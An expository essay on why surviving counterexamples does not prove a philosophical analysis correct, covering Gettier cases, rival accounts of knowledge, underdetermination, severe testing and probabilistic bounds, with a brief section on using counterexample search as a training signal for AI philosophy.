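# Why surviving counterexamples does not establish a positive philosophical analysis

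## How philosophers test a definition with counterexamples

Conceptual analysis is the part of philosophy that tries to state exactly what a concept such as knowledge, justice or friendship covers. A philosopher proposes a definition, other philosophers look for situations that it gets wrong, and the proposer repairs the definition or gives it up. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, from about 375 BC, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes. Socrates replies by imagining a friend who lends you a weapon while sane and asks for it back after going mad. Returning the weapon would settle the debt, but it would hardly be just. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, report that philosophy graduate students still do this as a pastime, with one person proposing definitions and another looking for counterexamples.

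### What an analysis has to get right

An analysis gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for something to fall under a concept. A condition is necessary if everything that falls under the concept meets it. A set of conditions is sufficient if everything that meets all of them falls under the concept. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor but not sufficient, since unmarried women are not bachelors.

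The most discussed example concerns knowledge, in the sense of knowing that something is so (as opposed to knowing a person, or knowing how to ride a bicycle). According to the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, or JTB for short, a person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true,
2. S believes P, and
3. S is justified in believing P.

The truth condition is there because nobody can know a falsehood. Nobody knows that eighty-four is a prime number, however sure they feel. The belief condition excludes people who have not made up their minds. "Justified" means roughly that S's evidence properly supports the belief. S need not have argued for it, and most people who know that five plus five is ten have never tried. JTB is often called the traditional analysis, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) describes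 its wide acceptance as something of a convenient fiction. The people who spelled it out in the twentieth century were mostly its critics.

The words "if and only if" make JTB a claim about every possible situation, including those that have never occurred. Even if every justified true belief that anyone has ever held happened to be knowledge, JTB would still be false if someone could have a justified true belief that was not knowledge. Philosophers can therefore test an analysis with invented stories. A case is a real or imagined situation to which someone applies an analysis, and a verdict is a judgement on whether the concept applies in that case. The extension of a concept, or of an analysis, is the set of all possible cases to which it applies. Let K(c) mean "the concept applies in case c" and A(c) mean "case c meets the conditions of the analysis". The analysis has the right extension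 if, for every possible case c, K(c) holds exactly when A(c) does.

A counterexample is a case in which the analysis and the correct verdict disagree. The analysis is too broad if A(c) holds and K(c) does not. For example, suppose we define knowledge as true belief. William flips a coin and feels certain, for no reason, that it will land tails, and it does. By this definition he knew it would, but he was only guessing. The analysis is too narrow if K(c) holds and A(c) does not. One definition in Drucker and Mahowald's study was that a game is an activity done for fun, but a stressed professional poker player who takes no pleasure in playing is still playing a game.

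Fixing an analysis that is too broad tends to make it too narrow, and vice versa, because adding a condition can exclude genuine instances and dropping one can admit false ones. Some philosophers have thought that the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief (JTB) is already too narrow. Colin Radford argued in 1966 that a quiz contestant who correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but thinks he is guessing, may know the date without believing it, because he once learned it and never forgot. His reading of the case remains controversial, and most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) still hold that all three conditions are necessary. The more serious objections to JTB have come from cases that suggest it is too broad.

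Philosophers use imagined stories in several ways, and only some are meant as counterexamples. Cohnitz (2020) sorts them by purpose in *Thought Experiments and the (Ir-)relevance of Intuitions in Philosophy*. Plato's prisoners in a cave, who mistake shadows for real things, illustrate his picture of ordinary knowledge by analogy. Textbook trolley problems, which ask whether to divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, are often puzzles that philosophers start from when building a theory. Verdicts about a story can count as evidence against a theory only when a philosopher offers the story as a counterexample, and Cohnitz thinks this happens less often than the usual lists of famous cases suggest.

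### Gettier's ten coins

Edmund Gettier's short paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) presented the counterexamples that made JTB famous. Gettier's targets included two close variants of JTB that A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm had published in the 1950s.

Gettier assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumes that if S is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P, and accepts Q as a result, then S is justified in believing Q.

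Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers from this that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the president was wrong. Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, though he has not counted them.

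Smith's conclusion that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket meets all three conditions. It is true, Smith believes it, and he is justified in believing it because he deduced it from something he had strong evidence for. JTB therefore counts it as knowledge. But the conclusion is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, which he doesn't know about, while he believes it because of a count of the coins in someone else's. Gettier concludes that Smith does not know it, so JTB is too broad.

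In *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, Turri gives a recipe for such cases that he takes from Linda Zagzebski. The refuter starts with a well-justified belief, adds bad luck that would normally make it false, then adds good luck that makes it true after all. In the ten-coins story, the bad luck is that Smith gets the job himself, and the good luck is that he also has ten coins in his pocket. The recipe makes new cases easy to produce, but philosophers were producing them long before it existed. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who run towards a mirage and find water there by chance, under a rock.

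Gettier concluded only that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. He did not argue that any of the three conditions was unnecessary, and he offered no analysis to replace the one he attacked.

### One failure against many successes

A counterexample can refute a thesis because the thesis makes a universal claim. The claim that every odd number greater than 1 is prime holds for 3, 5 and 7 but fails for 9, so it is false, even though it holds for 11 and 13. Someone who stopped checking at 7 would have found no counterexample, but the claim would still have been false. Karl Popper's philosophy of science centres on this asymmetry, that a single contrary instance can refute a universal claim but no finite number of favourable instances can prove one.

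An analysis is a universal claim, so the same logic applies. Gettier's argument is that if JTB is correct, Smith knows, but Smith does not know, so JTB is not correct. This argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. It would be invalid to argue that if JTB is correct, William's coin guess is not knowledge, and his guess is not knowledge, so JTB is correct. Those premises can be true and the conclusion false, because many other analyses also exclude William's guess.

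One early repair of JTB illustrates the point. Smith inferred his true conclusion from a false belief about Jones, so a natural proposal was to add a fourth condition, that S has not inferred P from any falsehood. The amended analysis gives the right result for the ten coins and for the other case in Gettier's paper. In another case, James sits on a park bench, looking at what he takes to be a dog in a field. It is a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, but a real dog is a few feet away from it, hidden from James. He has a justified true belief that there is a dog in the field, and arguably he has not inferred it from anything, since he simply looked. Most philosophers would say that he does not know there is a dog in the field, so the amended analysis fails even though it handles the cases that prompted it.

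In this report, a survivor is an analysis for which nobody has so far found an accepted counterexample. Survival therefore depends partly on the people searching. In 1923, Bertrand Russell described a person who glances at a stopped clock at the right moment and gets a true belief about the time without knowing the time. The story fits the recipe for refuting JTB, and it had been in print for more than thirty years when Ayer and Chisholm published the definitions that Gettier attacked.

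A counterexample can itself be mistaken. Turri reports that Stephen Hetherington thinks people in Smith's position do know, though only barely. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Mizrahi (2015) argues more generally that when an analysis conflicts with a verdict about a case, it strictly follows only that either the analysis is false or such verdicts are a poor guide to the truth.

### The refutation signal

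This asymmetry has a practical attraction for people who want AI systems to do philosophy. Developers train language models partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In arithmetic the score can come from the right answer, and in programming from running the code. Answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls the biggest part of the challenge in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research group Forethought. The online essay *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* argues that philosophy is in a worse position than drawing hands, which image generators were slow to master, because good examples are scarce, more are hard to produce, and it is not easy to recognise how well a problem is being solved.

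There are still reasons to want the skill of applying definitions to unfamiliar cases. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith argues that AI systems will have to apply human concepts such as honesty and manipulation in situations people have never faced, sometimes when no human can follow the details well enough to advise. Philosophers do something similar when they ask how a proposed analysis of knowledge applies to a Gettier case. Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes for himself, also allows that philosophy may be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other research that experiments cannot settle.

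A refutation signal seems to offer a way round the difficulty. It is feedback only on whether anyone has found an accepted counterexample to a thesis. In training, a proposer model would offer an analysis, a refuter model would search for a counterexample, and a human or machine judge would accept or reject whatever the refuter produced. The proposer would earn reward when the refuter failed, and the refuter when it succeeded.

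Counterexamples are appealing because they look much easier to check than a whole theory. To assess a theory of knowledge, a judge has to compare it with its rivals, weigh its simplicity, and ask whether it fits what we think about evidence, belief and luck. To assess the ten coins case, a judge reads one paragraph and decides whether Smith meets the three conditions and whether he has knowledge. A reader with no theory of knowledge can attempt both. Bentham's Bulldog argues more broadly that people can generally recognise philosophy that is better than what they can produce, and proposes that philosophers grade AI systems' reasoning, with the best of those systems then grading the next generation. That plan does not rely on counterexamples alone.

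It is unclear how much easier the check is. Drucker and Mahowald had language models alternately propose counterexamples and repair definitions, without training the models on the results. They then asked five people with philosophical training to judge 60 of the counterexamples. Pairs of judges agreed on whether a counterexample was valid for between 57% and 78% of the items, depending on the pair.

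### What survival might support

Suppose that the judges are reliable, that the search has been long and competent, and that an analysis has come through it. People who point to that record may have any of three claims in mind:

1. The analysis has the right extension. It fits the correct verdict in every possible case, including all those that nobody has thought of.
2. The analysis explains the concept. Its conditions are what make something an instance of the concept, and they show why the clear instances belong together.
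3. The concept is worth keeping. Sorting things in this way serves some purpose well enough that nobody should replace the concept with a better one.

A definition can fit every possible case without explaining the concept it defines. Take the proposal that a person knows something if and only if an infallible judge of knowledge would say so. No case can refute it, because the judge is right by stipulation, but it doesn't explain what knowledge is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that even if some other condition matched knowledge in every possible case, that would probably not be enough for an analysis, though philosophers disagree about what more is needed. A definition can also be partly explanatory even if it gets some cases wrong. If Gettier is right, the justified true belief (JTB) analysis has the wrong extension, but it still helps explain why a lucky guess falls short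 of knowledge. Nor does a correct analysis show that a concept is worth using. A botanist could have a flawless analysis of "weed" and good reason to classify plants by some other concept.

Each claim therefore needs its own test. Extension comes before explanation and worth because it is the only one of the three that counterexamples test directly.

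## Why many incompatible definitions survive the same cases

An analysis applies to every possible case, but philosophers have given verdicts on only some of them. Even if all those verdicts are correct, an analysis that fits them has rivals that fit them equally well and disagree with it about other cases. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several incompatible theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with a shopping bill. If you know that a friend spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, you know that she did not buy six oranges, but you cannot tell whether she bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

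### Counting the survivors

Suppose that ten yes-or-no features settle whether someone knows a proposition, such as whether it is true, whether she believes it, whether she is justified in believing it, whether she inferred it from a falsehood and whether she could easily have been wrong. Ten such features give 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of case. We specify an extension by deciding whether each kind counts as knowledge, so there are 2^1024 possible extensions, a number with 309 digits. Each extension belongs to some analysis, even if an ugly one, because we can list the kinds that count and define knowledge as falling under one of them.

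Now suppose that philosophers settle verdicts on forty different kinds of case. Each verdict eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so only about one in a trillion survives all forty. That still leaves 2^984 candidates, a number with 297 digits. These candidates differ only in their verdicts on the other 984 kinds of case.

Exactly half of the surviving definitions apply to any given unsettled kind of case. Reversing a survivor's answer on that kind, while leaving its other answers alone, produces another definition that fits the forty verdicts. The survivors therefore come in pairs that differ only on that kind, and one definition in each pair applies to it. Counting survivors gives no guidance about the forty-first case. Even after 1,023 verdicts, two candidates would remain, and they would differ on the last kind.

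Assuming that truth, belief and justification are all necessary for knowledge, but not enough, reduces the number of candidates. It rules out knowledge in 896 of the 1,024 kinds and leaves open only the 128 in which someone has a justified true belief. If all forty verdicts concern those 128 kinds, 2^88 candidates survive, or about 300 trillion trillion. All of them amount to justified true belief plus some further condition.

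Real concepts do not come with a list of ten features, so even more definitions can fit the same cases. Similarly, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph. Each new point rules out infinitely many curves but leaves infinitely many others.

### Grue, and a rival to JTB

Most of the 2^984 survivors would look absurd if anyone wrote them out, but an absurd analysis may never clash with an accepted verdict. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman gave the best-known reason to think so, using an invented colour word.

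Pick a future date, say the start of 2030. An object is grue if someone first examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far has been green. Every one of them has also been grue, since all the examinations took place before 2030. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". The two claims disagree about emeralds that are still in the ground when 2030 begins, which should be blue if all emeralds are grue. (No emerald has to change colour. The ones examined in time are green and stay green.)

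We can do the same to JTB. According to an analysis we can call JTB-2030, S knows P if and only if either

1. someone discusses S's case before 2030, and S has a justified true belief that P, or
2. nobody discusses S's case before 2030, and S has a true belief that P.

JTB-2030 agrees with JTB on every case discussed so far, including William's coin guess and Gettier's ten coins, so it gets the same cases right and the same cases wrong. The two definitions disagree about lucky guesses in stories first told in 2030 or later. Under JTB-2030, those guessers know, although William does not.

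Gettier refuted JTB, but the construction also works on analyses that nobody has refuted. Let A be any analysis that has survived every case discussed so far, and let A* agree with A on those cases and give the opposite answer on all others. Then A* has survived the same cases, and if A is correct, A* is wrong about every case that nobody has discussed.

An obvious objection to JTB-2030 is that whether you know the time cannot depend on whether a philosopher has written about you. That is surely right, but it is a general principle about knowledge that no one could infer from the verdicts on discussed cases alone.

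### Three accounts that philosophers have defended

Nobody has ever believed JTB-2030. Philosophers have, however, defended many analyses that give the right result in Gettier's cases, and these disagree with one another too. Three of them are:

1. No false premises: S knows P if and only if S has a justified true belief that P and has not inferred P from any falsehood.
2. Safety: S knows P if and only if S truly believes P and could not easily have believed P falsely.
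3. Achievement: S knows P if and only if S's belief is true because S formed it skilfully.

The no-false-premises account is the early repair of JTB that the robot dog defeats. Ernest Sosa proposed the safety condition in 1999. It requires that a belief could not easily have been false, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on knowledge explains in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been. A belief is safe if it is true in every nearby world where the person holds it, meaning every such world that differs only a little from the actual one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* lists Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard as its other leading defenders. They claim that safety is necessary for knowledge, and Williamson does not offer an analysis. Treating safety as enough to turn true belief into knowledge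 is therefore a simplification.

The achievement account is also Sosa's, and he explains it with an archer. Suppose a gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust happens to blow it back. The archer shot well and hit the target, but she didn't hit it because of her skill. Sosa calls a belief apt when it is true because of the believer's skill, and he identifies knowledge with apt belief.

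All three accounts imply that Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket:

- As Gettier sets out the case, he inferred it from a falsehood about Jones.
- He could easily have had nine coins in his own pocket. He would still have believed the same thing, because of the coins in Jones's pocket, and he would have been wrong.
- He counted carefully and reasoned correctly, but that does not explain why his conclusion is true. The president's mistaken assurance is like the gust that blows the arrow off course, and Smith's own ten coins are like the gust that blows it back.

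The robot dog case defeats only the no-false-premises account. James's belief is not safe, because the real dog could easily have wandered off. It is also not apt, because he was looking at a robot, so his skill at recognising dogs does not explain why he was right. We need another case to choose between the safety and achievement accounts.

### Fake barns

Carl Ginet thought of a good candidate, which Goldman (1976) published in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in plain view, and believes it is a barn. Most of us would say he knows it is. But suppose that, unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at a real one. Goldman thinks we would then be inclined to withdraw that claim.

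If Henry had looked up a little earlier, he would have taken a facade for a barn. On the usual way of applying the safety account, he does not know, because he could easily have been wrong. The result for the achievement account is less clear. Henry used a good ability to recognise barns, on a real barn, and got it right. Sosa concludes that Henry's belief is apt and that Henry knows. He tries to explain away the contrary impression by saying that Henry lacks a more demanding state, which he calls reflective knowledge. Other defenders of the achievement account could avoid this result by saying that Henry loses his ability to recognise barns among the fakes, or that he keeps it but owes his success here mostly to luck.

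If we keep to Sosa's version, the three accounts give the following results:

| Case | No false premises | Safety | Achievement (Sosa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and the ten coins | does not know | does not know | does not know |
| James and the robot dog | knows | does not know | does not know |
| Henry and the fake barns | knows | does not know | knows |

A settled verdict on Henry would eliminate either safety or Sosa's version of the achievement account, but there isn't one. Turri reports that intuitions divide, and that William Lycan thinks Henry does know. Turri also argues for that verdict, using the case of a hooligan who stands where Henry stood and destroys the same barn with a bazooka. It seems clear that the hooligan knows he is destroying a barn. But he has the same evidence as Henry and uses it in the same way, so Henry must know too. Turri admits that someone could run the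 argument in reverse and conclude that neither knows, though he doubts that this would seem as obvious as the verdict on Gettier's own cases.

People outside philosophy mostly agree with Lycan. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (2014), Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues gave fake-barn stories to members of the public. Participants attributed knowledge, though less readily than in an ordinary case, and older participants were less likely to do so than younger ones. Adding more fakes made no difference. This counts slightly against the safety account, since more fakes should make a mistake easier, although a defender could say that a few are enough. Weinberg's *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* reviewed this and later work and found very little evidence that people generally deny knowledge in fake-barn cases.

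These studies do not prove that Henry knows, since most people could be wrong about him. But nobody can rule out the safety account or Sosa's by citing a disputed verdict, so both survive for now.

Juan Comesaña's Halloween party case also fails to settle the matter, for a different reason. The host asks Judy to direct the guests. She gives everyone the same accurate directions, but if she sees Michael, the host will move the party so that he cannot find it. Michael never comes. One guest very nearly wore a realistic Michael costume, and if he had, Judy's directions would have misled him. Comesaña thinks that this guest knows where the party is, even though he could easily have been wrong. A defender of safety can save the account by replying that the world in which the guest wears the costume is not near enough to count, but must then say what makes a world near enough. Williamson thinks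 that we may sometimes have to decide whether someone knows before we can decide whether the belief is safe. If so, safety cannot serve in an analysis of knowledge, and no verdict about the party or barn cases could refute the safety condition.

### Which disagreements a new case could end

Underdetermination is transient if current evidence does not decide between two theories but further evidence could, and permanent if no possible evidence would. The underdetermination between green and grue is transient, because someone could dig up an emerald in 2030 and look at it. So is that between safety and Sosa's account, provided that there is a correct verdict on Henry and philosophers can find it. In the example with 1,024 kinds of case, all the underdetermination is transient, because any two extensions differ on at least one kind of case, and a verdict on that kind would eliminate one of them.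 But it would take 984 more verdicts to leave only one extension.

Bas van Fraassen's standard example of permanent underdetermination comes from Newton's physics. The theory makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no experiment could tell us which. The equivalent for analyses would be two definitions that agree in every possible case, such as defining a triangle as a polygon with three sides or as a polygon with three angles. Any counterexample to one would also be a counterexample to the other.

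Some cases may also have no correct verdict. Seifert (2015), in *The Impact of Underdetermination on the Philosophical Method of Cases*, discusses Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers has a different chemical composition. Putnam thought this liquid was not water because its composition is different, but Hugh Mellor saw nothing wrong with saying that water varies in composition. If we go by familiar samples on Earth, both men apply the word "water" correctly.

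The sociologist Barry Barnes concluded from this dispute that past uses of a word never fix how it applies to the next case. People judge how similar the new case is to old ones, and the community decides what to accept. On this view, a new case ends a disagreement only because people decide how to treat it, and until then there is no right extension for an analysis to have. Seifert is sympathetic to the view but concedes that Barnes originally offered little argument for it beyond the disagreement itself. Putnam and Mellor could also disagree because one of them is wrong. Still, anyone who hopes that an analysis has the right extension assumes that Barnes is mistaken about the concept in question.

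### Whether artificial rivals matter

One might reply that we needn't worry about JTB-2030. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher similarly argues that critics of a scientific theory should produce a rival explanation, and then we can consider whether it is serious enough to threaten our confidence in the theory.

Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's article on underdetermination, agrees that rivals built by formula prove little. André Kukla had pointed out that for any theory, we can construct another on which the world obeys the original theory when observed and behaves differently the rest of the time. Stanford replies that this is no better than Descartes's evil demon, who might be deceiving us about everything. Such a rival threatens all our beliefs equally, so it raises no special problem for science. The same goes for JTB-2030. We could construct a similar rival to the claim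 that bread is nourishing, but nobody doubts the claim for that reason.

I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it relies on a distinction between serious and unserious candidates that does not come from the verdicts. Suppose that, in the example with ten features, a serious analysis must be a plain list that requires some features to be present, requires others to be absent and ignores the rest. With three options for each feature, there are 3^10 = 59,049 serious analyses. To find the right one, we can take one case of knowledge and change each feature in turn, keeping the others fixed. If the verdict changes from yes to no, the analysis must require that feature to be as it was in the original case. Otherwise, the analysis must ignore it. Eleven verdicts are therefore enough to single out one analysis, whereas forty verdicts left 2^984 candidates when every extension was allowed.

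The restriction to lists of independent conditions could easily be a mistake. Sosa's account requires the belief to be true because of the believer's skill, and a list that mentions truth and skill separately leaves out that connection. If Sosa is right, a philosopher who considered only such lists would never arrive at the correct analysis, however many correct verdicts she collected.

It is also hard to say in general what makes a rival unserious. Goodman argued that whether a word's definition includes a date depends on which words we start with. We need a date to define "grue" but not "green". Let "bleen" be defined like "grue", with green and blue swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if first examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so her definition of "green" would include a date. Even if some analyses are simpler or more natural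 than others, this may not help much with the rivals that philosophers care about. Weinberg points out that it is far from obvious whether justified true belief is more natural than true belief produced by a reliable process, and he finds it hard to see how anyone could find out.

### Rivals nobody has thought of

Kitcher's demand for a rival is fair to critics who have only a formula to offer, but it would be risky to assume that somebody has already produced every serious rival. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory when their evidence also supported radically different theories that nobody had yet conceived. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's, and the evidence for Newton's also supported the mechanics that replaced it. Each case of underdetermination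 was transient, but new cases kept arising. Stanford infers that our best current theories probably have serious rivals that we have not thought of.

Refuting an analysis's known competitors does not show that the analysis is correct. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about theories of light in the early twentieth century. Refuting the theory that light is a stream of particles does not show that light is a wave, because it might be something else. Similarly, if philosophers agreed that Henry knows there is a barn in front of him, that would eliminate the safety account, but it would not show that Sosa's account is correct.

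The history of epistemology seems to fit Stanford's pattern. A philosopher in 1964 could have checked the no-false-premises account against Gettier's two cases and found that it worked. The same verdicts also fit the safety condition that Sosa proposed 35 years later and his account of apt belief. She could not have compared her account with those rivals, because nobody had yet formulated them in Sosa's terms.

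Stanford admits that the historical record is fallible evidence, and several philosophers of science have criticised his argument. Refuters can also get ahead of proposers in one way. Zagzebski argued in 1994 that her recipe for Gettier cases works against any analysis that adds a condition to JTB, so long as meeting the condition does not guarantee that the belief is true. The refuter follows the recipe as before, but starts with a belief that also meets the extra condition. If she is right, this argument refutes infinitely many analyses, including the no-false-premises account and ones that nobody has proposed. It does not apply to safety or aptness, because a belief cannot be safe or apt unless it is true. Nor does it apply to unconceived analyses that guarantee truth in some other way.

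## How much evidence survival gives

We rely every day on arguments from a lack of contrary evidence, although "nobody has disproved it, so it is true" is a bad argument for ghosts. Someone who opens the fridge and sees no milk concludes that there is none, and she is nearly always right. If she glances at a patterned carpet and sees no contact lens, she should conclude very little, because she could easily have missed one. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some such arguments are legitimate reasoning about probabilities, and that the textbook fallacies are weak versions of the same reasoning.

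Philosophers' failure to find a counterexample to an analysis is a good reason to believe it if they would probably have found one by now if the analysis were false, but hardly a reason at all if they would probably have missed it.

### Corroboration and severe tests

Karl Popper thought we should ask which tests a theory has withstood, and he called a theory that stands up to them corroborated. He did not think that passing tests makes a theory probable. Not having failed yet is not enough for corroboration, since anyone can invent endless theories that fit the accepted observations. The tests must be severe, and a theory that rules out a lot can face more severe tests than one that rules out little. Popper's example was a soothsayer whose predictions are so cautious and vague that they would probably have come true anyway, so their success is no evidence of her powers.

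Popper called corroboration an "evaluating report of past performance" (quoted in Sprenger 2015, *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*). Corroboration helps scientists choose which hypothesis to work with next, but a highly corroborated theory need not be true. On this view, an analysis's long record of surviving counterexamples would give us no reason to think that it has the right extension.

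It seems too pessimistic to say that theories can be refuted but never verified. Williamson (2023) points out in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* that scientists have verified by normal standards that blood circulates. They have not proved it by the highest conceivable standard, but nobody has refuted a theory by that standard either, because the observations against a theory can be mistaken.

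The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has tried to say when passing a test is good evidence. According to Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, data support a hypothesis only if

1. the hypothesis agrees with the data, and
2. it would very probably not have agreed so well if it were false.

William's lucky coin guess is a poor test of JTB by this standard. JTB gives the right result, but so would almost any false analysis that requires a believer to have evidence. The ten coins case is a much better test, at least for an analysis whose author did not have it in mind.

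Mayo adds that sincerely trying to find flaws does not make a test severe. Someone with poor eyesight who searches the carpet with determination and finds nothing has not shown that the lens isn't there. Mayo (2006) complains that Popper asked for severe tests but could not show that any particular test was severe, because he allowed himself only deductive logic. Saying that a search would probably have found a flaw if there were one is a claim about the search's reliability, and nobody can deduce that from the fact that the search found nothing.

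Discarding unfavorable results can also make a test less severe. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, describes a group at Duke University that claimed to predict which chemotherapy would work for a given cancer patient. A whistleblower revealed that the group had checked its model only on the samples it fitted best, discarding more than half of the originals. When researchers elsewhere kept all the test samples, the predictions were no better than chance.

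Philosophers who propose analyses can end up in a similar position without any dishonesty. The no-false-premises account gets Gettier's two cases right, but philosophers added its fourth condition to deal with those cases, so it would have fitted them whether or not it was correct. The robot dog case was a real test, and the account failed it. Mayo allows that the same data can sometimes both suggest a hypothesis and test it severely. But if a philosopher was bound to end up with some analysis that fits the known cases, only cases she did not have in mind can count much in its favour.

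Popper tried to measure corroboration with a number that would reward theories that say a lot, which are improbable to begin with. But Sprenger shows that when hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, Popper's own formula gives a higher score to whichever was more probable at the start. He also proves that no measure of the same general kind can reward both informativeness and successful prediction while meeting a few other modest conditions. It is easier to put a number on how probable the analysis is, but, as Mayo would point out, that is a different question from how well it has been tested. Physicists thought that the Higgs particle probably existed well before they had tested the idea properly, around 2012.

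### A sum with a hundred analyses

Suppose we have a hundred analyses, each of a different concept, and ten are correct. A refuter examines all hundred and finds a flaw in 90% of the false ones. Suppose also that nobody ever accepts a mistaken counterexample to a correct analysis. (The next section drops this last assumption.) The refuter eliminates 81 of the 90 false analyses, leaving 9 along with the 10 correct ones. The probability that a randomly chosen analysis is correct is 0.1 before this test, and about 0.53 (10 out of 19) if it is chosen from the survivors.

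A weaker refuter, who finds a flaw in only 30% of the false analyses, eliminates 27 of the 90 and leaves 63. Then 10 of the 73 survivors are correct, so the probability that a given survivor is correct is about 0.14. The record looks the same with either refuter, since every survivor has faced a search that found no flaw.

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If p is the probability that the analysis is correct before the search, and d is the probability that the refuter finds a flaw if there is one, then after an unsuccessful search the probability is

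p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Starting from 0.1, the refuter would have to catch nearly 99% of false analyses to bring the probability up to 0.9.

Many weak refuters may together be as effective as a strong one, but only if they don't all tend to miss the same flaws. If seven refuters each independently have a 30% chance of finding any given flaw, all seven will miss it only about 8% of the time, and an analysis that survives them would have a probability of about 0.57 of being correct. But philosophers read the same papers and learn the same stories, so they tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 60% of false analyses have a flaw that each refuter has an even chance of spotting, and the other 40% have a flaw that none of them would ever think of. Each refuter still catches 30% of false analyses overall, but the 40% survive however many refuters search, so the probability that a survivor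 is correct never rises above about 0.22.

It is hard to tell which of these situations we are in. We could measure how often a refuter finds the flaw in analyses we already know to be false, but we know they are false because somebody found the flaw. The sample would leave out analyses whose flaws nobody can think of, so the measured rate would be too high.

### When several analyses survive

The probability of a surviving analysis also depends on how many rivals remain. Suppose Sosa's account of knowledge has a probability of 0.08 and the safety account 0.04, with the other 0.88 spread over analyses that disagree with both. Philosophers then search for counterexamples and eliminate rivals that held nine tenths of that 0.88. Sosa's account rises to about 0.38 and the safety account to about 0.19. Both are now much more probable, but Sosa's account is still twice as probable as the safety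 account.

When two analyses agree about every case in the search, the verdicts on those cases cannot favour one over the other, because either both analyses fit them or neither does. If we end up preferring Sosa's account, we must have preferred it from the start or have some reason that does not come from the cases. A case about which the two disagree, such as Henry and the fake barns, could favour one of them, but only if philosophers could agree on a verdict.

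If ten incompatible analyses of one concept survive, at most one of them has the right extension, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and average at most 0.1. One may have a probability of 0.53, but then the other nine have at most 0.47 between them. These limits hold however long and hard the refuters have searched for counterexamples.

The number of survivors is also evidence about how good the refuters are. At least nine of the ten surviving analyses are false. If philosophers had only ever proposed those ten, a refuter who catches 90% of false analyses would have had to miss all nine, and the chance of that is about one in a billion if the misses are independent. In that case we should conclude that the refuter is not nearly that good. If philosophers had proposed a hundred incompatible analyses, we would expect a 90% refuter to leave about ten. But the probabilities of a hundred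 incompatible analyses sum to at most 1, so they average at most 0.01 before the search, and the formula above raises a probability of 0.01 only to about 0.09. A starting probability of 0.1 is therefore generous for any concept with many competing analyses.

Mayo's idea of severity runs into the same difficulty when the hypothesis is a large theory. Newton's theory of gravity passed many tests that general relativity, which replaced it, would also have passed, so those tests could not have shown that Newton's theory was false. Mayo's account works better for narrower claims, because severity depends on whether a method could uncover a particular kind of error. Decades of stories about lucky guesses severely test the claim that the safety account excludes lucky guesses, but they are a much weaker test of the claim that it gets everything right.

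### How many cases would be enough

Learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies how many examples a program needs in order to learn a rule. It offers a more encouraging result, which needs neither a starting probability nor an estimate of the refuter's skill. Schapire and Cofer (2018) prove it in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes from Princeton. Let H be the set of candidate analyses and |H| the number of them. Let m be the number of cases that philosophers test, ε the error rate that we are willing to tolerate, and δ the risk that we are willing to take of being misled. Then it is enough to have

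m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The proof is short:

1. Call an analysis bad if it gives the wrong result in more than a fraction ε of cases. If we pick a case at random, a bad analysis gets it right with a probability of less than 1 − ε.
2. If we pick m cases independently, the bad analysis gets all of them right with a probability of less than (1 − ε)^m.
3. There are at most |H| bad analyses. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that any bad analysis gets through all m cases is less than |H|(1 − ε)^m.
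4. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), that chance is also less than |H|e^(−εm).
5. We want it to be no more than δ. Setting |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ, taking logarithms and rearranging gives the formula.

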